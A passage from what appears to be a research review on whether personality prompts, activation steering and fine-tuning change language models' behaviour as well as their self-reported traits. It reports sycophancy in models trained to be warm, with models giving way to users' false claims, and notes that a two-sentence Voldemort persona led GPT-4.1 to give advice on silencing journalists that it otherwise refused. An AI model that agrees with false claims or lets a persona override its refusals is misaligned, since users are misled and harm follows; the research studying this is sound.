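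| Trait prompt | Coefficient for self-report of that trait | Coefficient for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | Sycophancy: −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | Risk-taking: −0.14 to 0.20 |

The coefficients come from regressions that predict the prompt from the scores. This exaggerates the contrast between the two measures, so coefficients of 4.4 and 0.32 don't mean that self-reports moved 14 times as far as sycophancy. Small coefficients are easier to interpret, and if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, 0.32 corresponds to a rise in sycophancy of at most about 0.3 standard deviations. This is close to the 0.36 by which behaviour changed in the human experiments that Webb and Sheeran collected.

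The coefficient of 0.32 was also highly significant (*p* < 0.001), so at least one way of writing the agreeableness prompt made models more sycophantic. In their introduction, Han and colleagues quote only a coefficient of 0.03, which makes the result look more uniform than it was. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still describes the effect on behaviour as "little or inconsistent". The lay summary published with it refers to a "much weaker effect" on models' behaviour than on their self-reports, which fits the sycophancy results better. None of the coefficients for risk-taking was significant.

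The self-regulation prompt had large effects on other self-rated traits. It raised conscientiousness even more than self-regulation (coefficients of 4.2 to 4.8) and lowered agreeableness and openness. Han and colleagues expected low agreeableness to make a model take more risks and high conscientiousness to make it take fewer, so the changes in these two traits might have partly cancelled each other out in the card game.

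The agreeableness experiment could have missed an effect for a different reason. It compared agreeable prompts with default ones and included no disagreeable prompt. Since models already tend to describe themselves as agreeable, the researchers may have compared agreeable models with slightly more agreeable ones.

Pooling the models could also have hidden an effect. In the default-trait data, higher self-rated agreeableness was associated with less sycophancy in the six small models and more sycophancy in the six large ones. Both associations were significant, but the estimate for all 12 models together was close to zero. If an agreeableness prompt also pushed small and large models in opposite directions, a regression with a single coefficient for all models would show very little effect.

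Both predictions are also open to doubt. The study cited for the link between agreeableness and sycophancy is about theory of mind, and the card game has a correct answer because its instructions are to maximise points. A null result on either task is therefore weaker evidence than one on a task that researchers had validated on people.

The result may also depend on the models tested, none of which was a reasoning model. In the default-trait study, the links between traits and behavior in Qwen3 235B had the same direction as in humans 82% of the time, the only score clearly above chance. GPT-4o scored 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, while the smaller Llama and Qwen models scored between 43% and 50%.

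### High and low personas on validated scenarios

ActTraitBench comes closer to a fair test because Yang and colleagues prompted each trait in both directions and kept only scenarios in which people's responses had correlated with the matching trait. For each of 14 models, they averaged how far its questionnaire and scenario scores were from the targets, which were 4 for a high persona and 2 for a low one.

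The misses also imply a minimum change in behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the high target by 0.690 points on average and the low target by 0.432. Its average behaviour score was therefore at least 3.31 under the high personas and at most 2.43 under the low ones, a difference of at least 0.88. The last column of the table shows the results of the same calculation for other models.

| Model | Average miss, self-report | Average miss, behaviour | Smallest possible difference in behaviour between high and low personas |
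|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

In 12 of the 14 models, behaviour missed the target by more than self-report did, as Yang and colleagues emphasise, although in five of those 12 the difference was less than 0.06 points. But behaviour still changed a good deal. The personas were meant to produce a difference of 2 points, and the average model produced at least 0.82. Only Qwen3 1.7B may have hardly changed. This differs from what Han and colleagues found, even though both papers describe a gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour.

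A model can miss a target score by overshooting it as well as by responding too little to the persona. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated itself 4.80 on agreeableness and 4.92 on openness with no persona, so its average miss of 0.81 from the high target of 4 was probably an overshoot. Counting an overshoot as poor compliance makes the model's self-reports look less responsive than they were.

However, the behavioural scores may be too high, because the judge also reads each model's explanation, in which the model can repeat its persona. Scoring only the chosen numbers would show how much of the 0.82 remains without the explanations.

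#### Asking the model to reflect first

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap with a prompt that makes a model reflect before it decides. The model has to write down its traits and how strong they are, which of them the situation involves, and how to act consistently with this self-description. With this prompt, the average gap score for 13 models fell by 21%, from 1.130 to 0.892. The score fell for every model except Qwen3 8B, where it rose by 25%.

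Much of that improvement may come from mentioning the persona again. Yang and colleagues compared the reflection prompt with four simpler ones on seven models. The reflection prompt reduced the gap by an average of 0.416, compared with 0.330 for a plain reminder of the persona and 0.141 for general self-reflection. Step-by-step reasoning and a series of probing questions made almost no difference, so longer reasoning alone is not enough to reduce the gap.

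The reflection prompt's advantage over the reminder comes almost entirely from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without that model, the average reductions are 0.26 and 0.25. Gemini's own reduction also varied widely, from 0.41 in the comparison of 13 models to 1.36 in the comparison of seven. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments used a single paired run, and the gap between Gemini's two results shows that a single run is weak evidence.

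They also tested the reflection prompt after removing one of its three steps at a time, and the average reduction dropped to between 0.05 and 0.13. They conclude that every step contributes. But these shortened versions did much worse than the plain reminder, which has none of the steps, and it isn't obvious why two steps of reflection should be less useful than none. Random variation could account for some of the difference.

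Even a reliable improvement would be hard to interpret as a stronger trait, because the last step is an instruction to act consistently and the gap score measures consistency. A developer who only wants a chatbot to stay in character may not care whether the trait is stronger, and for that purpose a reminder is easy to add and worth trying.

### What 500 users noticed

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, asked people to judge chatbots' behaviour. They built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o, using adjectives from Serapio-García and colleagues' nine-level prompts. For each Big Five trait, they drew ten random sets of five adjectives describing a high level of the trait and ten sets of five describing a low level, and strengthened the adjectives with "extremely". They combined each of the 100 descriptions with each of five jobs: interviewing an applicant, advising on public-service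 problems, supporting someone in distress, planning a trip and teaching.

Each chatbot answered three personality questionnaires. Then each of 500 participants did a task with one chatbot and rated its personality on a 15-item questionnaire, with three items per trait. These ratings are a loose measure of what the chatbot does. They depend on how it behaved in the conversation, but users can only report their impressions, and much of those impressions probably comes from tone.

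The chatbots' scores on the three questionnaires correlated strongly with each other, at about 0.85 on average, but much less with the users' ratings. The table gives the correlations with the users' ratings alongside the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. The middle column is calculated from the published averages and covers the 400 chatbots whose prompts concerned other traits.

| Trait | Users' rating, low prompt | Users' rating, prompt about another trait | Users' rating, high prompt | Correlation of self-report with users' ratings |
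|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.27 | 3.74 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 1.69 | 4.03 | 4.11 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.55 | 4.00 | 4.14 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 1.79 | 1.97 | 2.76 | 0.33 |
| Openness | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.75 | 0.23 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that self-report questionnaires are a poor way to evaluate a chatbot's personality. Their data support that conclusion but don't show that the prompts failed. Users gave higher ratings under the high prompt than under the low one for every trait, and the difference for agreeableness was 2.4 points, more than half the scale.

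The correlations look weak partly because they include all 500 chatbots, although each trait was prompted in only 100 of them. Among the 400 chatbots not prompted about extraversion, for example, differences in self-rated extraversion were mostly side effects of prompts about something else. Each chatbot also had only one rater, whose impression after a short conversation is a noisy measure. That noise would lower the correlations even if the self-reports were accurate.

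The agreeableness row supports the suspicion that Han and colleagues had too little contrast. A prompt for extremely high agreeableness made GPT-4o seem barely more agreeable than a prompt about another trait, while a prompt for extremely low agreeableness made it seem far less agreeable. The 400 chatbots in the comparison group each had an extreme level of some other trait, so they are not a neutral baseline. But researchers who used only a high prompt and a similar comparison group would have found a difference of 0.08 points and probably concluded that the prompt did nothing.

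Neuroticism showed the opposite pattern, with most of the change under the high prompt. In both cases, the prompt had more effect when it pushed against GPT-4o's usual pleasant, calm manner.

The effect of prompting for conscientiousness also depended on the chatbot's task. In travel planning, users gave chatbots prompted to be highly conscientious an average conscientiousness rating of 4.60, and those prompted to be unconscientious 3.20. In social support, the averages were 3.93 and 3.97, so a study that tested only social support would have found no transfer. A badly organised itinerary is easy to notice, whereas a chatbot comforting someone has few chances to be disorganised.

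Self-reports were equally poor at predicting how highly users rated the conversation, with no correlation larger than 0.17 in either direction. Users' ratings of the chatbot's traits predicted this better, especially in travel planning, where conscientiousness correlated with user experience at 0.76 and agreeableness at 0.71. But the same person gave both ratings, and someone who enjoyed planning a trip may well have rated the chatbot generously on everything.

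### Sharing money

Behaviour changed more clearly in the dictator game, in which a player divides $100 with a coworker who has no say. In *Interpolative Decoding*, Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025) set the strength of a trait by combining the model's predictions under two opposite prompts.

They write several sentences describing a person very high in a trait and several describing a person very low in it. For each token the model is about to produce, they calculate its scores under both prompts. In the version they used for the game, the combined score of a possible token *t* is

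*A*(*t*) + λ[*A*(*t*) − *B*(*t*)]

where *A* is the score under the high prompt, *B* is the score under the low prompt, and λ sets the strength. A standard function (softmax) then turns the combined scores into probabilities. They preferred this version to a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, which tended to jump from one extreme to the other on a questionnaire.

The formula gives the high prompt's scores when λ is 0 and the low prompt's when λ is −1. Values between −1 and 0 interpolate between the prompts, and values outside that range exaggerate the difference between them. For the dictator game, Yeh and colleagues used values from −30 to 30 in steps of 10, so every setting except 0 went far beyond either prompt. The experiment therefore did not test the intermediate levels that the method can produce.

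The traits came from HEXACO, a model of personality that adds honesty-humility (sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed) to traits similar to the Big Five. The correlation between the setting λ and the amount given was 0.74 for honesty-humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. These correlations measure how steadily the gifts rose with λ, not how many dollars they rose by.

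Human research shows the same order. People high in honesty-humility give more, agreeable people give somewhat more, and emotionality makes no difference. The emotionality result is a useful control, because exaggerating two prompts this much could distort a model's output. If distortion alone changed how much the model gave, the emotionality prompts should have changed it too.

The wording of the prompts could explain the same order more simply. The sentences for high honesty-humility include "You never take advantage of others for their personal gain" and one about having no interest in a lavish lifestyle, so a model that follows them when dividing money has little reason to keep most of it. The agreeableness prompts concern matters such as temper, which have less to do with sharing. Because the traits that matter most in people also have the wording closest to the task, the game can't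 show whether a model is generalising from a trait or following a fairly specific instruction.

Yeh and colleagues chose concrete descriptions because, in their experience, "You have a short temper, reacting aggressively if someone misbehaves" works better than "You are ill-tempered and quarrelsome". They didn't report comparing the two styles on the dictator game, so it's unknown how much the concrete wording contributed.

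A separate experiment tested questionnaires on the Big Five. The targeted trait level correlated with the model's answers at 0.69 to 0.83, depending on the trait. The experiment used different traits and prompts from the game, so comparing the two can't show whether prompting changed gifts more or less than self-reports.

Another of their experiments, based on the cooperative board game *Pandemic*, used prompts even more closely related to the choice. One prompt instructed the model to pay attention to tactical information, and the other to prioritise social relations. The model then chose between a city that its teammate suggested and one that a threat report favoured. As λ moved towards the tactical prompt, the model followed its teammate less often, with a correlation of −0.82. This is stronger than any of the dictator-game correlations, but the prompt was almost a direct instruction about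 which advice to follow.

### Cooperation in repeated games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) summarise an experiment, published by Sakai and colleagues earlier that year, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played a repeated version of the game. Prompted agreeableness led all three models to cooperate, and Leon and colleagues note the concern that such models would be easy to exploit. They report the direction of the effect but not its size.

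The link between agreeableness and cooperation has more support in human research than the one between agreeableness and sycophancy. Leon and colleagues cite a study in which agreeableness strongly predicted people's cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. "Cooperative" is also a common adjective for agreeableness, so a model with that word in its prompt doesn't need to infer much to choose a cooperative option.

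Leon and colleagues ran their own experiment with Split or Steal, a conversational version of the prisoner's dilemma. If both players split, each gets 3 points. If one steals and the other splits, the one who steals gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, each gets 1. They gave four small open models 20 backstories in Portuguese, including a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit and a history student who refuses to take advantage of anyone, even if he loses as a result. Each model played one 15-round game with each backstory at each of two temperatures, for a total of 160 games and 2,400 rounds. The opponent was GPT-4.1 mini with no persona.

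Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one player stole from the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most games, whatever backstory they were given. The two Gemma models varied more.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 rate each backstory on the Big Five and divided the 20 into groups. Agents given backstories high in agreeableness or conscientiousness cooperated most consistently. Those given self-interested backstories stole more often but still mostly cooperated. Agents in the "analytical" group, which the researchers defined by high openness, stole from a cooperative opponent most often.

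That last result is very weak evidence about openness. The group has only two members, a detached woman who analyses everything first and a student who loves risk, and either description could explain stealing without openness. Leon and colleagues also cite a human study in which high openness predicted cooperation when real money was at stake, the opposite of their own result. They report no significance tests for the groups, and no model took a questionnaire.

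The self-interested backstories are more informative because several of them come close to telling the model to steal, yet cooperation remained the most common outcome. A prompt close to the task can therefore have a limited effect if the model strongly tends toward one option. The opponent may have contributed too, since a model has less reason to steal from a friendly partner who keeps splitting. Ministral also often announced its decision at the end of its message, so the opponent could respond to it.

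### Negotiation

Negotiations give a trait more ways to affect behaviour, because an agent can change its tone, its offers or its willingness to leave. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compares models with people in disputes between a buyer and a seller. With GPT-4, a one-unit rise in agreeableness lowered the agent's final score by 2.62 points when it was the buyer and by 3.32 when it was the seller. Both effects were highly significant.

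In the human data, no personality trait was significantly related to the final score. GPT-4's traits affected its results more than people's traits affected theirs. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that models describe a personality without acting on it. People in a dispute have many reasons to hold out or give way besides how agreeable they are, while a model may have little besides its prompt to base its choices on. Agents based on GPT-4 and Gemini were also more likely to walk away when their personality differed a lot from their partner's, but personality had no significant effect on whether people walked away.

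A final score is a fairly blunt measure because it also depends on the other party. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) cites research on bargaining games in which people and AI agents reached similar outcomes through different processes. Counting concessions or recording the first offer would show more directly what the trait prompt changed.

Some negotiation studies mainly measure language. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) simulated hiring negotiations and found that personality had the strongest effects of anything the researchers varied. High extraversion made conversations warmer and more positive, according to a language model judge and counts of emotional words. When real people took part, the AI's attributes, especially its transparency, mattered more than the participants' personality. Simulated people may therefore express their traits more strongly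 than real people do, at least in what they write.

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) shows how easily a language measure can become circular. Its prompt for high agreeableness includes the words "kind", "cooperative" and "empathetic". A language model judge rates the agent's side of a refund negotiation on an agreeableness scale whose top end is "kind, cooperative, empathetic". A high rating shows that the model sounded the way its prompt described, but not whether the agent accepted a smaller refund.

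### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison of any two to show why their results conflict. The table compares those with a reasonably clear task.

| Task | Did behaviour move? | Breadth of the prompted trait | Closeness of prompt to task | Room for the task to move | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Slightly, with some prompts | Broad | Indirect | Wide range of scores, but no low prompt | Yes, analysed separately |
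| Card game | Not detectably | Medium | Indirect | 0 to 32 cards, with an instruction to maximise points | Yes, analysed separately |
| ActTraitBench scenarios | Yes, usually less than self-report | Broad | Indirect, but linked to the trait in people | 0 to 99, plus an explanation | Yes, in a separate conversation |
| Chatbot conversations | Yes, most of all for agreeableness | Broad | Close, if users judged tone | Depends on the job | Yes, separate from the user's conversation |
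| Dictator game | Yes, for two of three traits | Broad, with concrete wording | Very close for honesty-humility | $0 to $100 | Only in an experiment on other traits |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes, for agreeableness | Broad | Close | Cooperate or defect in each round | Unclear from the published summary |
| Split or Steal | Somewhat, depending on the model | Whole backstories | Often very close | Little in two models that nearly always split | No |
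| Buyer-seller disputes | Yes, in GPT-4 | Broad | Fairly close | Offers, final score and walking away | Results compared with people's, not with self-ratings |

A trait's breadth can't be the main explanation, because the same broad trait, agreeableness, affected cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but did little in the moral dilemmas. Breadth probably does affect the size of a change, though. The foraging game is the only case here where researchers tried broad and specific prompts on the same task, and Big Five statements produced a narrower range of risk preferences than prompts about risk did.

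Session design doesn't explain it either. Kocielnik and colleagues found that giving the questionnaire and the task in one conversation can create a link between them or hide one. But behaviour also changed in Split or Steal, which had no questionnaire, and in the ActTraitBench scenarios, where the questionnaire was given in a separate conversation.

The results fit better with the idea that prompts change behavior more when they are closely related to the task. The clearest changes came from prompts about fairness before a decision about money and prompts about agreeableness before a decision to cooperate. The self-regulation prompt was less closely related to the card game and showed no effect. But these comparisons involve different models, traits and scoring methods. A direct test would keep the task fixed and vary only how much of the prompt's wording refers to it. In the dictator game,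 for example, researchers could remove the sentence about taking advantage of others and check whether the honesty-humility prompt still increases the amount given.

The range of the prompts could explain much of the difference. With equal numbers of runs under each prompt, a rise in sycophancy of 0.3 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between prompt and behaviour, compared with 0.49 for agreeableness in the dictator game. If behaviour changed linearly with the strength of the trait, a range of prompts between three and four times as wide would raise the correlation from 0.15 to 0.49 with no change in the underlying effect. The dictator game settings exaggerated the difference between two opposite prompts by a factor of ten or more, so they covered a far wider range than a comparison between an agreeable prompt and a default one.

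Adding a disagreeable prompt to the moral dilemmas would be an easy way to check this. If the disagreeable prompt reduced sycophancy much more than the agreeable prompt raised it, as happened with users' impressions of the GPT-4o chatbots, the original result would mostly reflect the choice of comparison. If neither prompt had much effect, the dilemmas themselves would be the more likely explanation.

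Behaviour followed the personas more closely in the largest Qwen3 model than in the smallest, but the largest was also a reasoning model, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of reasoning before a choice. Running the same model with reasoning turned on and off would isolate the effect of reasoning. It would also show whether the weak effects that Han and colleagues found were specific to models that answer immediately.

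## What a change in behaviour, or its absence, can show

Suppose a prompt tells a model "when a choice involves risk, you seek it", and the model then chooses riskier locations in the foraging game. The prompt has changed the model's behaviour, but perhaps only because it is nearly an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. The prompt "choose high-numbered locations" would probably have had the same effect, and it doesn't describe a personality trait.

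### Instruction or trait

The clearest changes in the experiments so far came from prompts close to the task, but those changes also show the least about a general trait. When a prompt describes the act that the task measures, the model only has to identify when to perform it. A change is harder to produce but more informative when the prompt is "you are adventurous" and the task is to plan a stranger's holiday, because the model has to infer how an adventurous character would plan it.

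Whether a model has a trait or is only obeying an instruction matters to someone deploying it, because customers will do things that nobody tested and the model's response could depend on which is true. Suppose a customer-service agent with an agreeableness prompt gives larger refunds. The company loses the same money in either case. But if a customer disputes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, an agent that is only following an instruction about refunds should still insist that it is, while a generally agreeable one might give way.

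Every trait prompt is an instruction of some kind, so showing that a model followed one doesn't rule out a trait. The evidence for a trait depends on how widely the model applies the instruction.

### Tasks that should change and tasks that should not

To test whether a prompted trait changes a model's behaviour, a researcher needs several tasks that have little in common except the trait, and others that the trait shouldn't affect. An agreeableness prompt should affect how many coins a model gives away, how small a refund it accepts and how bluntly it criticises a bad poem, but not its arithmetic or how it sorts a list of dates. Using several tasks also makes the average more reliable, though the average matters less here than which tasks change and which don't.

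| Task closest to the prompt | Other tasks related to the trait | Unrelated tasks | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | No change | No change | The model followed a specific instruction |
| Changes | Change | No change | The model applied the trait broadly |
| Changes | Change | Change | The prompt disturbed the model's behaviour in general |

Some of the unrelated tasks should use the same response format as the related ones. If a prompt makes a model favour large numbers, the model will give away more coins, but it will also give a higher estimate of how many beans are in a jar.

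It may be hard to get a model to apply a trait broadly by only naming it in the prompt. *Setoka* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, cites earlier work that raises the concern that such prompts produce a narrow set of stereotyped behaviours. For example, a model prompted to be agreeable might thank everyone but never concede a point. To address this, *Setoka* generates answers to the BFI-2 that add up to the desired trait scores, then turns those answers into a description of how a simulated user behaves. The resulting character is more varied, but the prompt also specifies more of the behaviour, so a change is easier to explain as instruction-following.

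#### Training one tendency and prompting the opposite

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, separated tendencies from instructions by setting them against each other. They trained four small models towards "thinking" (logic and consistency) or "feeling" (personal values and concern for others), two poles of the Myers-Briggs personality scheme. Each model learned from pairs of replies to prefer the one that showed the intended tendency. The researchers then tested the models with and without prompts, including prompts for the opposite tendency.

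The trained tendencies affected tasks that had little in common. When Llama 3.2 3B interpreted indirect answers to questions, the original model labelled 23.9% of the answers unclear, compared with 2.7% for the thinking version and 72.4% for the feeling version. In conversations about film recommendations, the feeling version asked for more information in 74.8% of its replies and the thinking version in 5.9%. Basic abilities barely changed. Of 24 accuracy changes on science questions, reading questions and school mathematics, 22 were smaller than 1.2 percentage points.

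This resembles the middle row of the table. But it isn't obvious why concern for others should make a model label more answers unclear, so some of these effects are better described as differences between two trained models than as confirmed predictions about a trait.

In the test with opposing prompts, the model chose between machines after seeing some of their past payouts. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 3B chose the machine with fewer past results.

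| Version of the model | No prompt | Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained towards feeling | 31.3% | 66.3% |

Without a prompt, the two versions differed by 43.0 points. With the same thinking prompt they differed by 12.3, so the prompt removed about 70% of the difference that training had made. Liu and colleagues conclude that trained tendencies are "not readily overridden by opposing instructions", but in this example a short prompt overrode most of the trained tendency, and in another of their examples the prompt reversed it.

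In the same study, a thinking prompt changed questionnaire answers much more than thinking training did in all three models that took the questionnaire under both methods. The prompt cut "feeling" answers to below 9%, compared with 30–41% after training. But on the machine task, the prompt moved Llama 3.2 3B by only 4.3 points, while training moved it by 9.9. A researcher who used questionnaire scores to choose between the methods would have picked the one that had less effect on that model's choices.

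### Rival explanations of a null result

Suppose instead that an agreeableness prompt raises a model's self-ratings but leaves its behaviour unchanged. The trait may not have carried over to behaviour, but five other explanations would also fit this result.

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The prompt was too weak | Describe the trait more fully, and see whether questionnaire items that share no words with the prompt also change |
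| The task can't register a change | Run a positive control, such as a direct order to behave in the predicted way |
| The trait has no real link to the task | Give people both the task and the questionnaire |
| The model's default behaviour is already at the limit | Look at its score without a trait prompt, then prompt for the opposite trait |
| The model's training resists the change | Try the same prompt on other models, or set the trait by training or steering |
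| The trait doesn't carry over | Rule out the other five, then run an equivalence test with enough data |

The baseline and the positive control are the checks that take the least work, so they should come first. Collecting data from people takes the longest, which is a good reason to start with tasks that someone has already validated.

According to *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), a study that gives models much richer psychological profiles, it is still an open question whether the gap between self-report and behaviour is a basic limit of language models or comes from descriptions that are too shallow. A fuller description is easy to try, but each added detail may make the prompt more like an order, so the details should come from parts of life unrelated to the task. In a test of whether an agreeable model gives way about Canberra, for example, the prompt could describe how the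 model treats its neighbours.

**Insensitive tasks.** In the Canberra conversation, the positive control might be "if a user disputes your answer, agree with the user". If the model still answers Canberra every time, the conversation can't measure agreeableness. If it gives way in 95 of 100 conversations, the task can register a change, but a direct order is much stronger than a trait. A test with 20 conversations per condition would easily detect a rise from 20% to 95% but would usually miss one from 20% to 35%. A milder control, such as a user who claims to be a geography teacher, would better show how small an effect the task can detect.

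**No link between trait and task.** In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored how deeply models adopted characters such as Voldemort and Marie Curie, and separately how far the models' behaviour drifted. Models could adopt the Curie character deeply with almost no drift. But the drift score mainly counts movement towards harmful or misaligned answers, which playing Curie faithfully doesn't call for. Even a perfect portrayal would score close to zero, so the low score doesn't show that the character failed to carry over into behaviour.

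Tests need both a high and a low prompt for each trait. Users found the GPT-4o chatbots barely more agreeable under a high-agreeableness prompt, but far less agreeable under a low one. If only the low prompt changes behaviour on a task, the trait is linked to the task and the model started near the top of the trait's range.

With a character in the system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 out of 1 for how deeply it adopted the character, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. Claude rarely refused the questions about its identity, but mostly kept answering as an assistant. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character training suppresses other personas, which is plausible, though their samples were small and they didn't test the training directly. The prompt was strong enough to make Llama adopt the character, but a researcher would still need stronger prompts, or another way of setting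 the trait, to learn whether Claude's behaviour could change at all.

A null result also applies only to the method that produced it. When Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 examples of Voldemort's biography, it introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. With a two-sentence system prompt, it introduced itself in nearly the same way but gave the advice.

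### Traits set by steering

An unprompted change in behaviour is harder to dismiss as instruction-following. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used activation steering to set traits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at once.

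For each Big Five trait, the researchers generated 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair described the same situation, such as a boss waiting for a project, but one showed how someone high in the trait would react and the other how someone low in it would. The researchers looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of sentence than the other. Then they strengthened or reversed each candidate while the model answered open questions, and kept one feature per trait that changed the answers coherently. The chosen features still separated the two kinds of sentence after the researchers paraphrased them all, so the features don't depend on particular words.

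Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with TRAIT, a benchmark in which a user describes a situation and asks for advice. The model reasons about the situation and picks an option. The trait score is the share of valid responses in which the model picks an option typical of someone high in the trait. The researchers also tested an existing type of persona prompt.

| Trait | No intervention | Steered high / low | Prompted high / low |
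|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 78% / 63% | 76% / 61% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 90% / 83% | 86% / 82% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 66% / 40% | 57% / 21% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 44% / 10% | 22% / 13% |
| Openness | 52% | 54% / 52% | 62% / 40% |

Steering moved all five traits in the intended directions, although the effect on openness was tiny. The persona prompt did little for conscientiousness and neuroticism, as Zhang and colleagues stress, but it did more than steering for extraversion and far more for openness. Averaged over the five traits, the gap between the high and low conditions was 17 percentage points for both methods.

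The neuroticism row shows how a second method can help explain a null result. The high prompt raised the score by only 1 point, which could have meant that the task was insensitive or that the model was already at its limit. Steering raised it by 23 points, which rules out both explanations. Either the prompt was too weak or training made the model less responsive to instructions to be anxious. For conscientiousness, steering added only 3 points to a default of 87%, so a score already near its limit is more likely to be part of the explanation.

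These scores mean little unless the model still gives sensible answers. An older steering method adds the average difference in the model's internal activity between high-trait and low-trait examples. It produced a neuroticism score of 93%, but only 14% of the responses were valid, and the score was based only on those. With the researchers' own method, at least 94% of responses were valid for every trait.

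The results come from one small model, and recommending an option to a user is closer to answering a vignette than to acting. Zhang and colleagues also ran the steered model on a test of social abilities. Steering towards extraversion improved its expressive skill and worsened its management of details, while steering towards agreeableness improved its anger management and worsened its performance on several tasks that call for self-assertion. Zhang and colleagues match these patterns to research on people. But with so many abilities and such a large human literature, one could find support for many different patterns. Steering towards neuroticism, for example, improved the capacity for social warmth, which few people would have predicted.

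### Traits set by training

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier manner changes what a model tells people. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

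The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages.) When the user sounded sad, the increase was 11.9 points.

Some questions included a wrong suggestion from the user, as in the Canberra example. One asked for the capital of France and added "I think the answer is London". On such questions, the warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. Most of that gap was there without the suggestion, so only about 4 points reflect a greater tendency to give way to the user.

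Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training in itself doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99.

Ibrahim and colleagues also included tasks that warmth shouldn't affect. Scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) hardly changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. This is close to the pattern that would indicate a broad trait, but the trivia result doesn't fully fit it. It isn't clear why a warm model should get more trivia questions wrong when no user has expressed an opinion, or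 why trivia scores should fall when MMLU scores barely change. The trivia questions required free-text answers, unlike MMLU, so the format may explain part of the difference. The researchers say they don't know which features of a task bring out the effect.

Nobody told these models to agree with users, so the result is better evidence of transfer than most prompt experiments provide. The training wasn't entirely neutral, though, because the warm style included "validating language", and a model that has learned to validate users' feelings is already closer to agreeing with their factual claims.

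Ibrahim and colleagues also put the warmth instructions in a system prompt for three of the models. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 points in Llama 70B when users stated a wrong belief. So prompting for a style can also change behaviour, and failing to find the effect with one prompt on one model would be weak evidence against it. Training isn't always the stronger method. Berczi and colleagues found that a system prompt made GPT-4.1 adopt a character at least as deeply as fine-tuning did.

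### How far a result travels

A researcher who finds a clear effect has found it in one setting, with one set of wordings, on one model, and it may not hold if any of these changes.

#### To other settings

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* tested the same high and low prompts for each Big Five trait in four kinds of conversation. The agent answered friendly questions about itself, argued with a seller over a refund, decided with a partner which of five artworks to save from a fire, and comforted someone who had failed an exam. In every conversation, its partner was an agent with no assigned personality. Two of the four kinds required a joint decision, so the researchers could record how often the pair agreed.

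| Trait | Refund dispute, high / low prompt | Saving artworks, high / low prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% / 0% | 90% / 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% / 0% | 50% / 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% / 20% | 80% / 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% / 0% | 90% / 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% / 10% | 90% / 30% |

The traits seem to matter much more when the pair is cooperating. But every figure is a multiple of 10, which suggests there were only ten conversations per condition. If so, the agreeableness result in the refund dispute comes from two agreements in one condition and none in the other. Only the neuroticism difference in the artwork task would be significant on its own (*p* ≈ 0.02), and it wouldn't be significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

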